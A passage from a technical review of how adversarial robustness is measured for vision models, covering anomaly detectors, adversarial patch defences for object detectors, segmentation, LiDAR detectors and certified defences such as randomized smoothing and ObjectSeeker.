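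With four reference images, 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced the undefended detector's AUROC on MVTec AD from 97.5% to 25.8%. The surrogate attack still seems far from the strongest possible, which casts doubt on Khan and Krawczyk's view that this drop confirms the surrogate is faithful. Mirzaei and colleagues reduced PatchCore's AUROC from 99.1% to 7.2% with a quarter of the budget. PatchCore is also undefended and searches a memory bank of patches, but the comparison isn't exact because the two detectors use different networks to compute features. The surrogate attack's loss may partly explain its weakness, because it raises the scores of defect-free patches even in defective images, which can keep the image score high.

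The defended score of 76.2% was measured under an attack that used the surrogate for the undefended detector and ignored the defence. Khan and Krawczyk also ran an adaptive attack, which averages the gradient over ten random shifts and passes it through the correcting network. This lowered AUROC to 67.1% on MVTec AD, and from 59.4% to 55.4% on MPDD, a set of metal parts. On VisA, however, AUROC was slightly higher under the adaptive attack (62.5%) than under the plain one (61.8%).

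On VisA, the gap between the plain and adaptive attacks was wider for the anomaly maps. Khan and Krawczyk score these maps by per-region overlap, which gives every defect the same weight regardless of its size. The score was 72.1% under the plain attack and 79.1% under the adaptive one. An attacker who knows more about the defence should be able to lower the score at least as much, so the adaptive search probably worked badly on this dataset.

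A smooth decline in AUROC as the attack budget grows does not rule out gradient masking, because masking can weaken an attack by a similar amount at every budget and leave the whole curve too high. Khan and Krawczyk use such a decline as another argument that their defence does not mask gradients. Under plain PGD, the defended AUROC falls smoothly from 97.9% to 67.0% as the budget grows from 0 to 16/255, whereas they expect a masked defence to collapse suddenly at some point. But their adaptive attack lowered AUROC to 67.1% at 8/255, which shows that the plain PGD curve was about 9 points too high at that budget.

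The defence appears to help, since its AUROC under the adaptive attack is far above the undefended detector's 25.8%. How it compares with COBRA is less certain. COBRA's AUROC falls to 34.2% at 8/255, but that attack ran 1,000 steps of PGD on COBRA's own score, while the attack on the defence ran 20 steps on a surrogate. A fair comparison would attack both detectors through the real score and through a surrogate, with the image score as the objective, and keep the worst result for each image.

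### Unknown objects on the road

Mirzaei and colleagues also tested COBRA on street scenes. They cut Cityscapes photographs into patches of 256 × 256 pixels and counted a patch as anomalous if it contained a person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, traffic sign or traffic light. AUROC fell from 81.7% on clean patches to 56.2% at 2/255 and 32.8% at 8/255.

This is only indirect evidence about road-anomaly segmentation. The detector gives each patch one score, based on its similarity to normal patches, and the "anomalies" are ordinary parts of traffic. A system for finding unknown objects has to mark them pixel by pixel, usually while a segmentation model labels the rest of the scene. An attack may affect that system's uncertainty score quite differently.

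A direct test would need separate attacks for missed objects and false alarms. To hide an object, the attack should lower the uncertainty of only that object's pixels. If a sofa covers 500 pixels and the road 500,000, a loss summed over all pixels would give the road a thousand times the weight of the sofa. To cause false alarms, the attack should raise the uncertainty of clear road, and the tester should count the separate false objects that appear.

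Pixel-level AUROC would be a poor summary of such a test because a large obstacle contributes far more pixels than a small one, and a car can hit either. The tester can instead fix a threshold and count an object as missed if too few of its pixels score above it. As with recall in object detection, the tester can then combine the results of several attacks image by image.

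## Worst cases beyond small pixel changes

The tests described so far let an attack change every colour value a little. Real images also vary in other ways. A pedestrian may wear a shirt with a bold print, mud may cover part of a lens, and a machine part may lie under the camera at an unusual angle. To cover these variations in a worst-case test, the tester has to replace the ℓ∞ ball with a different set of allowed changes.

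A worst-case score applies only to the set of changes tested. If set A contains every change in set B, a model's worst-case score over A can't be higher than its worst-case score over B. But many sets don't contain each other. Rotating a photograph by 30° changes many colour values by far more than 8 levels, and no rotation produces the fine noise that PGD finds. Neither score therefore bounds the other, and a model could score 5% under pixel noise and 60% under rotation.

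A changed image still counts as in-distribution if its correct label is known and the source of the test images could plausibly have produced it. Both conditions usually hold when ε is small, but larger changes must be justified for each application. A picture of a hazelnut turned by 40° is ordinary if hazelnuts reach the camera at random angles, but not if a machine lines them up first. A person holding a printed adversarial pattern is clearly still a person, but hardly any training photographs contain such a pattern, so a test with patches measures security more than in-distribution performance.

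### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch can have any colours but covers only a small part of the image, so its area takes the place of ε. If the mask M is 1 on the covered pixels and 0 elsewhere, p is the patch, and T rotates and scales it to fit the scene, the changed image is

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ T(p)

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 defences under the same conditions. The researchers used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to produce 94 patches, then placed them on pedestrian photographs and COCO images to make 94,000 test images. Each patch is universal, meaning one pattern has to work on average over many images. A separate search for each image could find more damaging patches, so the scores are probably loose upper bounds on worst-case performance.

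Most of the defences try to find the patch and remove it before the image reaches the detector. The table covers the nine that offer no guarantee. The other two are certified defences, which need limits on the size and number of patches. For each defence, the table gives the AP (in per cent) for detecting people under attacks meant to hide them, first averaged over attacks and detectors, then for the worst combination. Without a defence, the average AP was 30.74%.

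| Defence | Average person AP | Lowest person AP |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Adyolo | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 |

The average scores of NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard are within 0.6 points of each other, but their lowest scores differ by up to 15 points. A worst-case comparison should use the lowest scores, and NutNet's is clearly the best. On YOLOv7, however, the average AP under attack was lower with NutNet (63.66%) than without a defence (65.14%).

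Earlier papers often judged a defence by how accurately it located the patch, but Zheng and colleagues found this to be a poor guide. Against DM-NAP, a patch designed to look natural, NAPGuard located the patches most accurately of three defences, with an IoU of 35.0%, compared with 18.6% for PAD and 13.0% for NutNet. Yet its person AP was the lowest of the three, at 74.0%, compared with 84.6% for PAD and 81.3% for NutNet. Covering part of a patch may be enough to disable it, and covering all of it doesn't help if the mask also hides the person.

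They therefore recommend the AP of the attacked object, which agreed closely with the attack's success rate after the defence. The two scores agree partly because both come from the detector's final boxes. The agreement is still a good reason to use AP, because the defence is meant to make the detector find the person again.

For the worst case, AdvPatch, an ordinary patch, matters more than GNAP, a natural-looking one, because it is a much stronger attack. The SAC defense raised person AP under AdvPatch by 18.5 points, but only to 52.4%. Under GNAP, person AP was 73.5% with or without SAC, so natural-looking patches still seem the hardest to defend against.

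Many defences learn to recognise patches from examples, so unfamiliar patches can defeat them. With the SAC defence, average precision (AP) for detecting people was 4.2% under the AdvCloak patch attack. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection of patches, which did not include AdvCloak, and AP rose to 71.3%. The same retraining raised AP with Adyolo, another defence, only from 18.3% to 22.4%, so more varied examples don't always solve the problem.

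Zheng and colleagues call their dataset a worst-case test because they computed the patches on the detectors under attack, but those patches don't account for the defence. When they ran adaptive attacks, SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD was largely unaffected and DIFFender held up better than NutNet. They explain that PAD relies on a large segmentation model and DIFFender on a random diffusion process, which make useful gradients hard to obtain. That also describes gradient masking, so a better search might still break both defences.

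The explanation for Zmask and Jedi is more convincing. These defences detect unusually strong internal activations or unusually complex image regions, and a patch that avoids these properties is much less effective. Adaptive attacks therefore gain little, although both defences already performed badly against some ordinary patches.

Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches at different distances, angles and light levels. PAD, which had done well on digitally edited images, did worse than many other defences on these photographs because it tended to mistake people for patches.

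### Damage to one part of an image

Because segmentation models rely on context, damage to one region can cause errors elsewhere. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, confine the change to a mask M:

x′ = (x + δ) ⊙ M + x ⊙ (1 − M), with |δⱼ| ≤ ε

They then compute pixel accuracy separately inside and outside the mask. With S pixels inside and S̄ outside,

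A_in = (1/S) · Σᵢ Mᵢ · 1[pixel i is right]

A_out = (1/S̄) · Σᵢ (1 − Mᵢ) · 1[pixel i is right]

and the relative error is the share of the clean accuracy in that area that the model loses. If accuracy outside the mask falls from 80% to 20%, the relative error is 0.75. Attacks bring accuracy inside the mask close to zero for any model, so accuracy outside is the informative score.

The tests covered 14 models on Cityscapes. SegFormer-B1, a transformer, and DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone were almost equally accurate on clean images. With strong random noise on about half of each image, SegFormer-B1 correctly labelled 77.7% of the pixels in the undamaged part, compared with 58.1% for DeepLabV3. But DeepLabV3 was far more robust than a transformer when an attack perturbed a central square of 100 × 100 pixels at 16/255, which lowered the transformer's accuracy outside the square from 73% to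 25%. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues attribute both results to attention across the whole image, which lets the model draw on undamaged areas but also lets a small attacked area affect distant pixels.

They also argue that one attack per image is not enough to find the worst case. Separate attacks on roads, sky and cars each caused a different pattern of errors. An attack on all classes at once gave almost the same result as the attack on roads, probably because roads cover so many pixels. Their method therefore attacks the same square several times. Each new attack targets only the pixels that all earlier attacks failed to change, and a pixel counts as wrong in the final score if any attack changed it. For SegFormer models, with a square of 200 × 200 pixels at 16/255, the relative error outside the square rose from about 0.6 after one attack to about 0.95 after five.

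The higher figure doesn't describe any single image. Suppose that ten pixels lie outside the square, that one attack makes pixels 1 to 6 wrong, and that another makes pixels 7 to 9 wrong. The combined score is 10%, but the more damaging of the two images still has four correct pixels, or 40%. In general, with cᵢₐ equal to 1 if pixel i is right under attack a,

(1/N) · Σᵢ minₐ cᵢₐ ≤ minₐ (1/N) · Σᵢ cᵢₐ

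The left side is the share of pixels that no attack could change, and the right side is the accuracy on the worst single image. The combined score can therefore be lower than the true worst-case accuracy, so it isn't an upper bound. It measures how many pixels some perturbation of the square can make wrong, which is useful if one small object matters more than the whole map. A tester who wants the worst-case accuracy should keep the most damaging of the five images instead.

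Some of the increase may also come from a weak first attack. The set of targeted pixels stays fixed during each run, whereas the masked loss of Croce and colleagues drops pixels as soon as they are misclassified. In one example with PSPNet, the third attack alone affected the entire image, so a single perturbation could do this, but the first two attacks failed to find one.

The position of the square also matters. The main tests place it in the centre, where it can affect the most pixels in a convolutional network. Moving it to the bottom-left corner changed PSPNet's relative error by about 0.06 and the transformers' relative error very little. If the allowed set includes damage anywhere in the image, the tester has to search over positions too.

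### Rotation, hue and saturation

A set of realistic changes can have very few free parameters. Stangl, Arvinte and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation*, tested WinCLIP, which marks defects without training on the inspected product. For every image, they searched for the most damaging combination of a rotation θ, a hue shift δ_h and a saturation shift δ_s:

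maximise L(θ, δ_h, δ_s), with −90° ≤ θ ≤ 90° and −0.5 ≤ δ_s ≤ 0.5

L is the mean anomaly score of the defect-free pixels minus the mean score of the defective pixels. Before computing it, they rotate the anomaly map back by the same angle so it lines up with the correct labels. They use only objects on plain backgrounds, because rotation leaves empty corners and filling them in can create what looks like a defect.

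The rotation angle is hard to optimise because the loss has many local maxima, so each search runs five times, once from the unchanged image and four times from random settings, with up to 200 steps per run. The table gives pixel-level AUROC in per cent for three versions of CLIP. The "worst found" columns use the separate search for each image over all three parameters.

| CLIP version | MVTec AD, original | MVTec AD, worst found | VisA, original | VisA, worst found |
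|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16+ | 80.1 | 59.8 | 76.4 | 40.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 59.1 | 26.4 | 59.3 | 19.9 |
| ViT-L/14, adversarially trained | 37.7 | 24.2 | 30.6 | 16.5 |

Per-region overlap fell more. For ViT-B/16+, it dropped from 64.2% to 23.6% on MVTec AD and from 55.4% to 16.0% on VisA.

The adversarially trained version has lower worst scores than the other two versions, even though it loses the fewest points. Its AUROC starts much lower than theirs, below the 50% of random guessing even on the original images, so the size of the drop is a misleading measure of robustness here.

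Like all scores found by a search, those reported by Stangl and colleagues are upper bounds on the worst-case score, although the paper calls them lower bounds on performance. They report that changing colour alone generally did more damage than combinations that included rotation. But a search over angle, hue and saturation can always leave the angle at zero, so its true worst case is at least as bad as that of a search over hue and saturation alone. Wherever adding rotation gave a higher score, the search missed a worse setting. A tester could check for missed settings by trying a grid of values, because there are only three parameters. This isn't possible for pixel noise.

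Stangl and colleagues also applied the same change to every test image. On MVTec AD, a single hue shift changed the AUROC for pills and metal nuts by up to 15 points. This test is milder than choosing the worst hue for each image, but closer to what happens when a factory replaces a lamp and all the photographs change together.

These images may not be in-distribution. A cracked product is still defective after a hue shift, but the search put no limit on hue, and a factory that inspects brown hazelnuts never photographs blue ones. For defect-free products, even the label is uncertain, since an inspector could rightly reject a blue hazelnut. A tester could measure how much colour varies across the factory's cameras and lamps and search only within that range.

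### Scenes from image generators

Image generators allow much larger changes, such as different weather or a new object on the road. Researchers first used them in this way to test image classifiers. If G is the generator, c a text prompt and z the random input that determines the details, the allowed set is

{ G(z, c) : z ∈ Z, c ∈ C }

and the tester looks for the z and c that cause the worst result. The generator replaces the perturbation budget, because only images it can produce are in the set. *SeFaR* (2026) presents an adaptive search of this kind. It creates photorealistic variants with a diffusion model, identifies the features that best explain the failures, and then explores those features in more detail.

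*AUTHENTICATION* (2025) uses a diffusion model to look for rare object detector failures in driving scenes. The tested detector missed objects, misclassified them or detected objects that weren't there in 6.58% of the generated images. To check realism, the study compared 76 generated images with the original photograph of a car, and found no significant difference in similarity between images that caused failures and images that didn't. This is weak evidence of realism because the comparison can't show that either group is realistic, and if the percentage refers to the same 76 images, only five caused failures. Some of the images also had uneven road markings or unnatural objects.

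*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) adds generated objects to real street photographs and tests detectors that look for whatever a text prompt names. All of the detectors missed some objects. Location strongly influenced whether they found an object, and they consistently missed objects in some regions of the image. The study chose objects and positions at random and from fixed lists rather than by an optimised search, so worse scenes probably exist. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) uses image generators to test detectors for aerial photographs.

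Checking the labels is at least as important as checking realism. Suppose a tester requests 10,000 street scenes with a car, but the generator leaves out the car in 1% of them, and the detector misses 1% of the cars that are present. The search reports about 100 failures where there is no car and 99 where the detector missed one. Only 1% of the scenes have a wrong label, but about half of the reported failures do. The tester therefore has to inspect the failures, because a random sample of the generated images would make the labels look much more reliable than they are among the failures.

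Adding an object to a real photograph makes this inspection easier, since the tester knows where the object should be and the rest of the scene keeps its original labels. Segmentation is harder because the tester needs the new object's exact outline, including any shadow or reflection the generator drew around it. The most convincing check is to put a real object where the detector missed a generated one, which the street-scene study proposes as future work.

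### Simulated objects in three dimensions

A simulator avoids the labelling problem because it stores every object's position. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the driving simulator CARLA to compare physical attacks, such as patterns painted on cars or printed on clothes. CARLA can test every attack under exactly the same conditions, whereas the light and camera angle differ slightly between real photographs, which makes it hard to tell how much of a result comes from the pattern. The main datasets contain 7,200 images per attack, covering 10 kinds of weather, 5 distances and 16 viewing directions.

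The main comparison tests 48 detectors on 20 attacks and 4 control datasets under 7 sets of conditions, for a total of 8,064 evaluations. Tests with traffic signs add another 192 evaluations and bring the number of attacks to 23. Lian and colleagues use recall as their main score because it directly reflects missed objects. Recall suits attacks meant to hide a car or person, but it doesn't count detections of objects that aren't there.

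The attacks lowered the detectors' average recall by up to 50% for vehicles but by less than 20% for people. Lian and colleagues suggest that the vehicle attacks were more effective because many were designed for three-dimensional surfaces, while most clothing patterns were flat. The most recent detectors, including several YOLO versions, resisted most attacks.

That resistance is poor evidence of worst-case robustness. The benchmark uses existing patterns, many of them made for older detectors, so it tests whether those attacks transfer to a new detector. Winter and colleagues' results for DINO showed how misleading such a test can be. The scores are also averaged over weather, distance and angle, all of which strongly influence an attack's effect. A tester could use the same images to find the combination of conditions with the lowest recall, which would be closer to a worst case.

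Cars often have several cameras, and many detectors combine their images into a bird's-eye view, a map of features as seen from above. In *SABER*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) test such detectors by placing one adversarial object near other vehicles in the scene. They render it with the correct perspective in every camera, keep it in the same place from frame to frame, and hide any part that another vehicle would block.

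Without these restrictions, a search could draw a different object in each camera image and might find a lower score than any real object could cause. That score would not be an upper bound on the score in the worst physically possible case. *SABER* reports that its objects impair the detection of nearby vehicles from various viewpoints and distances.

### LiDAR detectors

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and measures their reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. An attack is allowed to add, remove or move points, since there are no colour values to change. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested four detectors with four white-box attacks and one black-box attack. PointPillars and PillarNeSt group the points into vertical columns, while CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D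 group them into small cubes.

The next table gives the relative loss of AP, in per cent, on the road-scene dataset nuScenes. In each cell, the first number is for cars and the second is for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The feature attack weakens the internal features that contribute most to detection.

| Detector | Added points | Moved points | Removed points | Feature attack | Black-box attack |
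|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 85.4 / 36.5 | 10.0 / 23.9 | 25.9 / 17.7 | 8.6 / 26.1 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
| PillarNeSt | 32.2 / 54.8 | 20.2 / 38.9 | 24.6 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 19.4 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| CenterPoint | 3.9 / 21.9 | 65.5 / 85.8 | 15.1 / 31.7 | 16.6 / 41.9 | −0.1 / 0.9 |
| FocalFormer3D | 7.8 / 31.8 | 38.9 / 81.5 | 20.6 / 34.8 | 17.5 / 30.1 | 0.3 / 2.6 |

Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that detectors based on columns are more robust than those based on cubes, which holds when the attack moves points but not when detectors are compared by their worst results. PointPillars loses 85.4% of its AP for cars when the attack adds points, the largest loss for cars of any detector. PillarNeSt has the smallest worst-case loss for cars, and PointPillars has the smallest for people on foot or on two wheels.

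They also describe the detectors as robust to black-box attacks, because the one they tried never reduced performance by more than 2.6%. This result shows only that one search found no point clouds that did more damage. The white-box attacks prove that such point clouds exist, although some may lie outside the set the black-box attack could search.

Average precision also doesn't measure all of the damage. Even when a detector found an object, the attacks often made its box face the wrong way, and a vehicle's planning software uses a car's direction to predict where it will go. The attacks that moved points or altered features worked about as well within 20 metres as at longer range, even though nearby objects reflect more points and should be easier to detect.

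In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) restrict the allowed changes to those that other researchers have produced with laser equipment. They simulate two attacks on recordings from the Waymo dataset. One inserts the points of a recorded vehicle into an empty part of the scene, and the other removes most or all of the points in a sector around a real vehicle. The benchmark draws positions at random within fixed limits instead of searching for the most damaging one, so a search could find lower scores. Zhang and colleagues have not tested the simulated results on real equipment.

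The phantom vehicles barely lower mean average precision (mAP), because each attacked scene contains only one phantom among many real vehicles and half of the recording is free of attacks. For MSF-8f, a detector that combines eight successive point clouds, mAP was 74.4% on clean data and 74.1% under the hardest setting, in which the phantom stays in one place as the car approaches. But the detector reported the phantom in 54% of cases. Many of the phantom boxes had a confidence above 0.7, so raising the confidence threshold wouldn't remove them.

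Removing points from a point cloud, like erasing a faint defect from a photograph, can remove the very thing the model is supposed to detect. When the simulated attack deleted every point in a 20° sector, all nine detectors missed the target in at least 94% of cases. A detector that uses only the current point cloud has almost nothing left to detect, so the failure is more a weakness of the sensor than of the model. Detectors with a memory could still use earlier point clouds, but in these tests they relied mostly on the current one.

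The more accurate detectors generally resisted removal better but were more likely to report vehicles that weren't there. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a common training method that copies vehicles from one recording into another, which may teach a detector to accept inserted vehicles as normal. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes from giving one detector an additional memory, which helped against removal but not against most insertions. Training the same detectors with and without copied vehicles would test this explanation directly.

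## Guaranteed bounds on the worst case

Several models, such as the DDC-AT segmentation models, lost their published robustness under stronger attacks. Later attacks cannot invalidate a certificate, because the minimum performance it guarantees also holds for changes to the input that no existing attack would find.

### Votes over noisy copies

Most certificates for large vision models use randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the guarantee they rely on. The method turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier, which makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. Colour values usually run from 0 to 1 in this research, so σ = 0.25 is about 64 on the 0–255 scale.

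Suppose that a share p of the noisy copies gets the label "car". Adding a change δ to the image shifts all the noisy copies by δ. The share labelled "car" may then fall, but never below

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

where ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The worst case is a classifier whose "car" region ends at a flat boundary at right angles to δ. No other classifier with the same p can lose more votes, so the bound holds however large or complicated f is. "Car" keeps its majority as long as its share stays above one half, which is certain for every change shorter than

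R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25, a share p of 75% gives a radius R of 0.17, and a share of 99% gives 0.58. Testers estimate a lower bound on p from a limited number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds at a stated confidence level, such as 99.9%.

### Medians for box coordinates

A detector outputs coordinates as well as labels, and a majority vote doesn't work for numbers. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, presented the first certified defence for object detectors. They take the median of each coordinate over the noisy copies. More generally, let h_p(x) be the value below which a share p of the noisy outputs falls. For every change shorter than ε,

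h_a(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), with a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)

For the median, p is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 0, so if ε equals σ, the median on the attacked image lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles on the original image. Chiang and colleagues used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which widens the range to the 7.5th through 92.5th percentiles.

The average would give a much weaker guarantee, because a few extreme outputs can shift it a lot. Suppose a coordinate can be anywhere from 0 to 600 pixels, and the predictions for all the noisy copies fall between 295 and 305, with an average of 300. If ε equals σ, the standard bound for the average is 95 to 505, because it uses only the average and the limits of 0 and 600. The bound for the median stays between 295 and 305.

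Once each of the four coordinates has a range, the tester looks for the box within these ranges that has the lowest IoU with the true box. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and high, and each coordinate of the predicted box can be up to 10 pixels off. The worst box measures 80 × 80 pixels and lies inside the true one, with an IoU of 0.64. If a correct detection requires an IoU of 0.5, the box is certified. If each coordinate can be up to 15 pixels off, the worst IoU is 0.49 and the box can't be certified.

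### From a changing list to fixed positions

The median only makes sense if the same position in the detector's output refers to the same object in every noisy copy. But the detector might find a dog and a car in one copy and only the car in the next. The first box then belongs to the dog in one copy and to the car in the other, and the median mixes the two.

Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by location and divide them into bins by class and by cell of a 3 × 3 grid over the image, so a dog detected in only some of the noisy copies no longer affects the boxes in the car bins. Compared with sorting by confidence without bins, this raised the smoothed YOLOv3's AP on clean COCO images from 17.6% to 32.0% and its certified AP from 1.2% to 4.2%. These results also depend on a network that removes most of the noise before detection. Without it, the best combination of sorting and binning had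 a clean AP of 9.5% and a certified AP of 0.4%.

The table shows results in per cent for three detectors on COCO, with a required IoU of 0.5. The certificate covers changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.36.

| Detector | Ordinary AP, clean | Smoothed AP, clean | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7 | 31.9 | 4.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3 | 30.5 | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5 | 29.9 | 1.5 |

Smoothing lowers clean AP by a third or more, and the guarantee covers little of what remains. Chiang and colleagues also ran the DAG attack on the smoothed YOLOv3 within the same radius, and recall fell by only 1.1%. They conclude that the certificate is probably very loose. They are probably right, because the worst-case box combines the worst value of each coordinate, and perhaps no single change to the image produces all those values at once. However, the attack used only 20 steps and estimated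 each gradient from five noisy copies, so it may have missed much worse inputs. The true worst case lies between the attack's result and the certified bound, which are far apart.

### Guarantees against patches

Certificates against adversarial patches rely on the patch covering only one part of the image, so they don't need noise. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates whether each location contains an object. Each feature in the second network depends on only a small window of the image. If the patch is 32 pixels wide, the window 17 pixels and the distance between windows 8 pixels, the patch can affect at most (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 features in each direction. The network limits how much any few features can influence its output, so the patch can't remove all evidence of a certified object. If the second network finds an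 object that matches none of the detector's boxes, the system raises an alert.

DetectorGuard guarantees that the system either detects part of the object or raises an alert. An alert doesn't give a car the pedestrian's location, however. With YOLOR, a fast one-stage detector, the system also raised false alerts on 5.2% of clean Pascal VOC images.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) works without alerts. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and hides each side of each line in turn, which gives 120 masked images. It then runs an ordinary detector on each one. For nearly any patch, some of the masked images hide it completely, and on those the detector works as if there had been no attack.

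The system must then remove duplicates without letting the patch delete the good boxes. It discards a box from a masked image only if a box of the same class from the full image covers more than 60% of it. Suppose an object covers 10,000 pixels, and a masked image without the patch gives a box of 6,000 pixels that lies entirely on the object. An attack can get this box discarded only by creating another that covers more than 3,600 of the same pixels. In either case, the final output has a box that covers more than 36% of the object. In general, a box b from a masked image guarantees a coverage of

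( 0.6 · |b| − |b outside the object| ) / |object|

where |·| is the number of pixels. An object counts as certified if, for every possible patch position, some masked image without the patch gives a box for which this value is above a threshold T.

The next table shows certified recall, the percentage of all real objects that are certified. The patch is a square covering 1% of the image, and T is 0. A distant patch is separated from the object by more than 10% of the image's width and height. The confidence thresholds are set to give 80% recall on clean Pascal VOC images and 60% on clean COCO images. The VOC rows use Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone, and the COCO rows use YOLOR.

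| Dataset | Patch position | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker, any class | ObjectSeeker, correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | Distant | 31.2 | 70.8 | 68.0 |
| Pascal VOC | Close | 23.0 | 58.0 | 55.2 |
| Pascal VOC | On the object | 10.4 | 26.9 | 22.5 |
| COCO | Distant | 13.7 | 44.6 | 41.5 |
| COCO | Close | 8.0 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| COCO | On the object | 3.0 | 18.1 | 15.5 |

If the patch can be anywhere, the figures for a patch on the object apply. ObjectSeeker then guarantees that it will detect 15.5% of COCO objects with the correct class, and it lowers clean AP by about one point. This is a far better trade-off between guarantee and clean accuracy than median smoothing offers, although the two certificates cover different changes to the image and use different scores.

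The guarantee is weaker than ordinary recall. With T = 0, a box that touches one corner of a pedestrian is enough, and a box around the whole photograph also counts because it covers the pedestrian completely. The certificate also doesn't limit how many false boxes a patch can create. Defending against more patches requires more masks. In a test on 200 VOC images with two patches of 0.5% each, YOLOR's certified recall was 51.7% for distant patches and 5.1% for patches on the object.

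Masking can also protect a segmentation model. Suppose a tester prepares a set of masks so that every allowed patch is covered by at least one of them, and the model labels a pixel correctly under every mask on the clean image. On the attacked image, the mask that covers the patch still gives the correct label, so an attack can't make all the masked copies agree on a wrong label. The system can raise an alert whenever the copies disagree. But a mask also hides pixels that need labels, so the model has to infer those labels from the surrounding pixels.

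### Interval bounds on IoU

A verifier can also analyse an ordinary network directly. Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with a range. If one value lies between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 5, their sum lies between 4 and 7. Repeating this through all the layers gives each output a range that contains every possible result and usually some impossible ones. The proof holds with certainty because it needs no random samples.

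*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a network that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. An existing verifier gives a range for each coordinate of the box, and the paper's method turns the four ranges into a bound on IoU. Ordinary interval arithmetic would make this bound too low, because it combines values that no single box can have together. For the 100 × 100 box with errors of up to 10 pixels, it combines the overlap of the smallest possible box (6,400 pixels) with the area of the largest (14,400 pixels), which gives 6,400/(10,000 + 14,400 − 6,400), or 0.36.

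Cohen and colleagues show that IoU never falls when a coordinate moves towards its true value, so the worst box must have every coordinate at one end of its range. Checking these combinations gives the exact minimum of 0.64. If the required IoU is 0.5, the exact method certifies this box, but ordinary interval arithmetic doesn't. The minimum is exact only for the given ranges, which may be too wide.

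This approach still works only on a small scale. The runway network has three convolutional layers and outputs exactly one box, so it needs no NMS. The tests used 40 images of 256 × 256 pixels and noise of at most 0.002 per colour value, or half a level on the 0–255 scale. The tests also covered uniform brightness changes of up to 0.02, or about 5 levels.

*COMMIT* (2024) computes a similar bound for three-dimensional boxes predicted by systems that combine several sensors. It divides the smallest possible shared volume by the largest possible joint volume. The result is a valid lower bound, but it can be loose for the same reason as ordinary interval arithmetic.

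### Certifying millions of pixels

Smoothing a segmentation model raises two problems. A single unstable pixel can prevent certification of the whole label map. Each pixel also needs its own statistical test, and a Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels. If each test has a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, an image could have up to about 2,100 false certificates.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) lets the model abstain on unstable pixels. A pixel gets a label only if the tests show that the model assigns it that label in more than a share τ of the noisy copies. All labelled pixels then have the same certified radius, R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ).

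The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, limits the chance of any false certificate in an image to 0.1% by dividing 0.1% by the number of pixels. Each pixel's test can then have an error probability of about 5 in 10 billion. With τ = 0.75 and 100 noisy copies, at least 98 copies have to agree, because 97 matching votes would occur by chance too often if the true share were only 75%. With τ = 0.95, even 100 matching votes are not enough, because they would occur with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, if the true share were 95%. With 500 copies, the probability that all of them match falls to 7 in a trillion, which is below the limit.

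Fischer and colleagues use the Holm correction, which is less strict. It tests the clearest pixels first and relaxes the limit as fewer pixels remain. Once about 77% of the pixels in a Cityscapes image have passed with 98 votes or more, 97 votes are enough for the rest.

The table gives results for HRNetV2, a full-size segmentation network, on 100 images from each dataset. The version of Pascal Context used here has 59 classes. "Scale" is the size at which the network processes the image, but the certificate always covers the full-size image. Accuracy, mIoU and abstentions are percentages.

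| Dataset | Scale | σ | τ | Radius | Accuracy | mIoU | Abstained | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Full | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 88 | 59 | 11 | 93 |
| Cityscapes | Half | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 86 | 54 | 10 | 76 |
| Cityscapes | Quarter | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 77 | 38 | 20 | 230 |
| Pascal Context | Full | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 55 | 22 | 22 | 19 |
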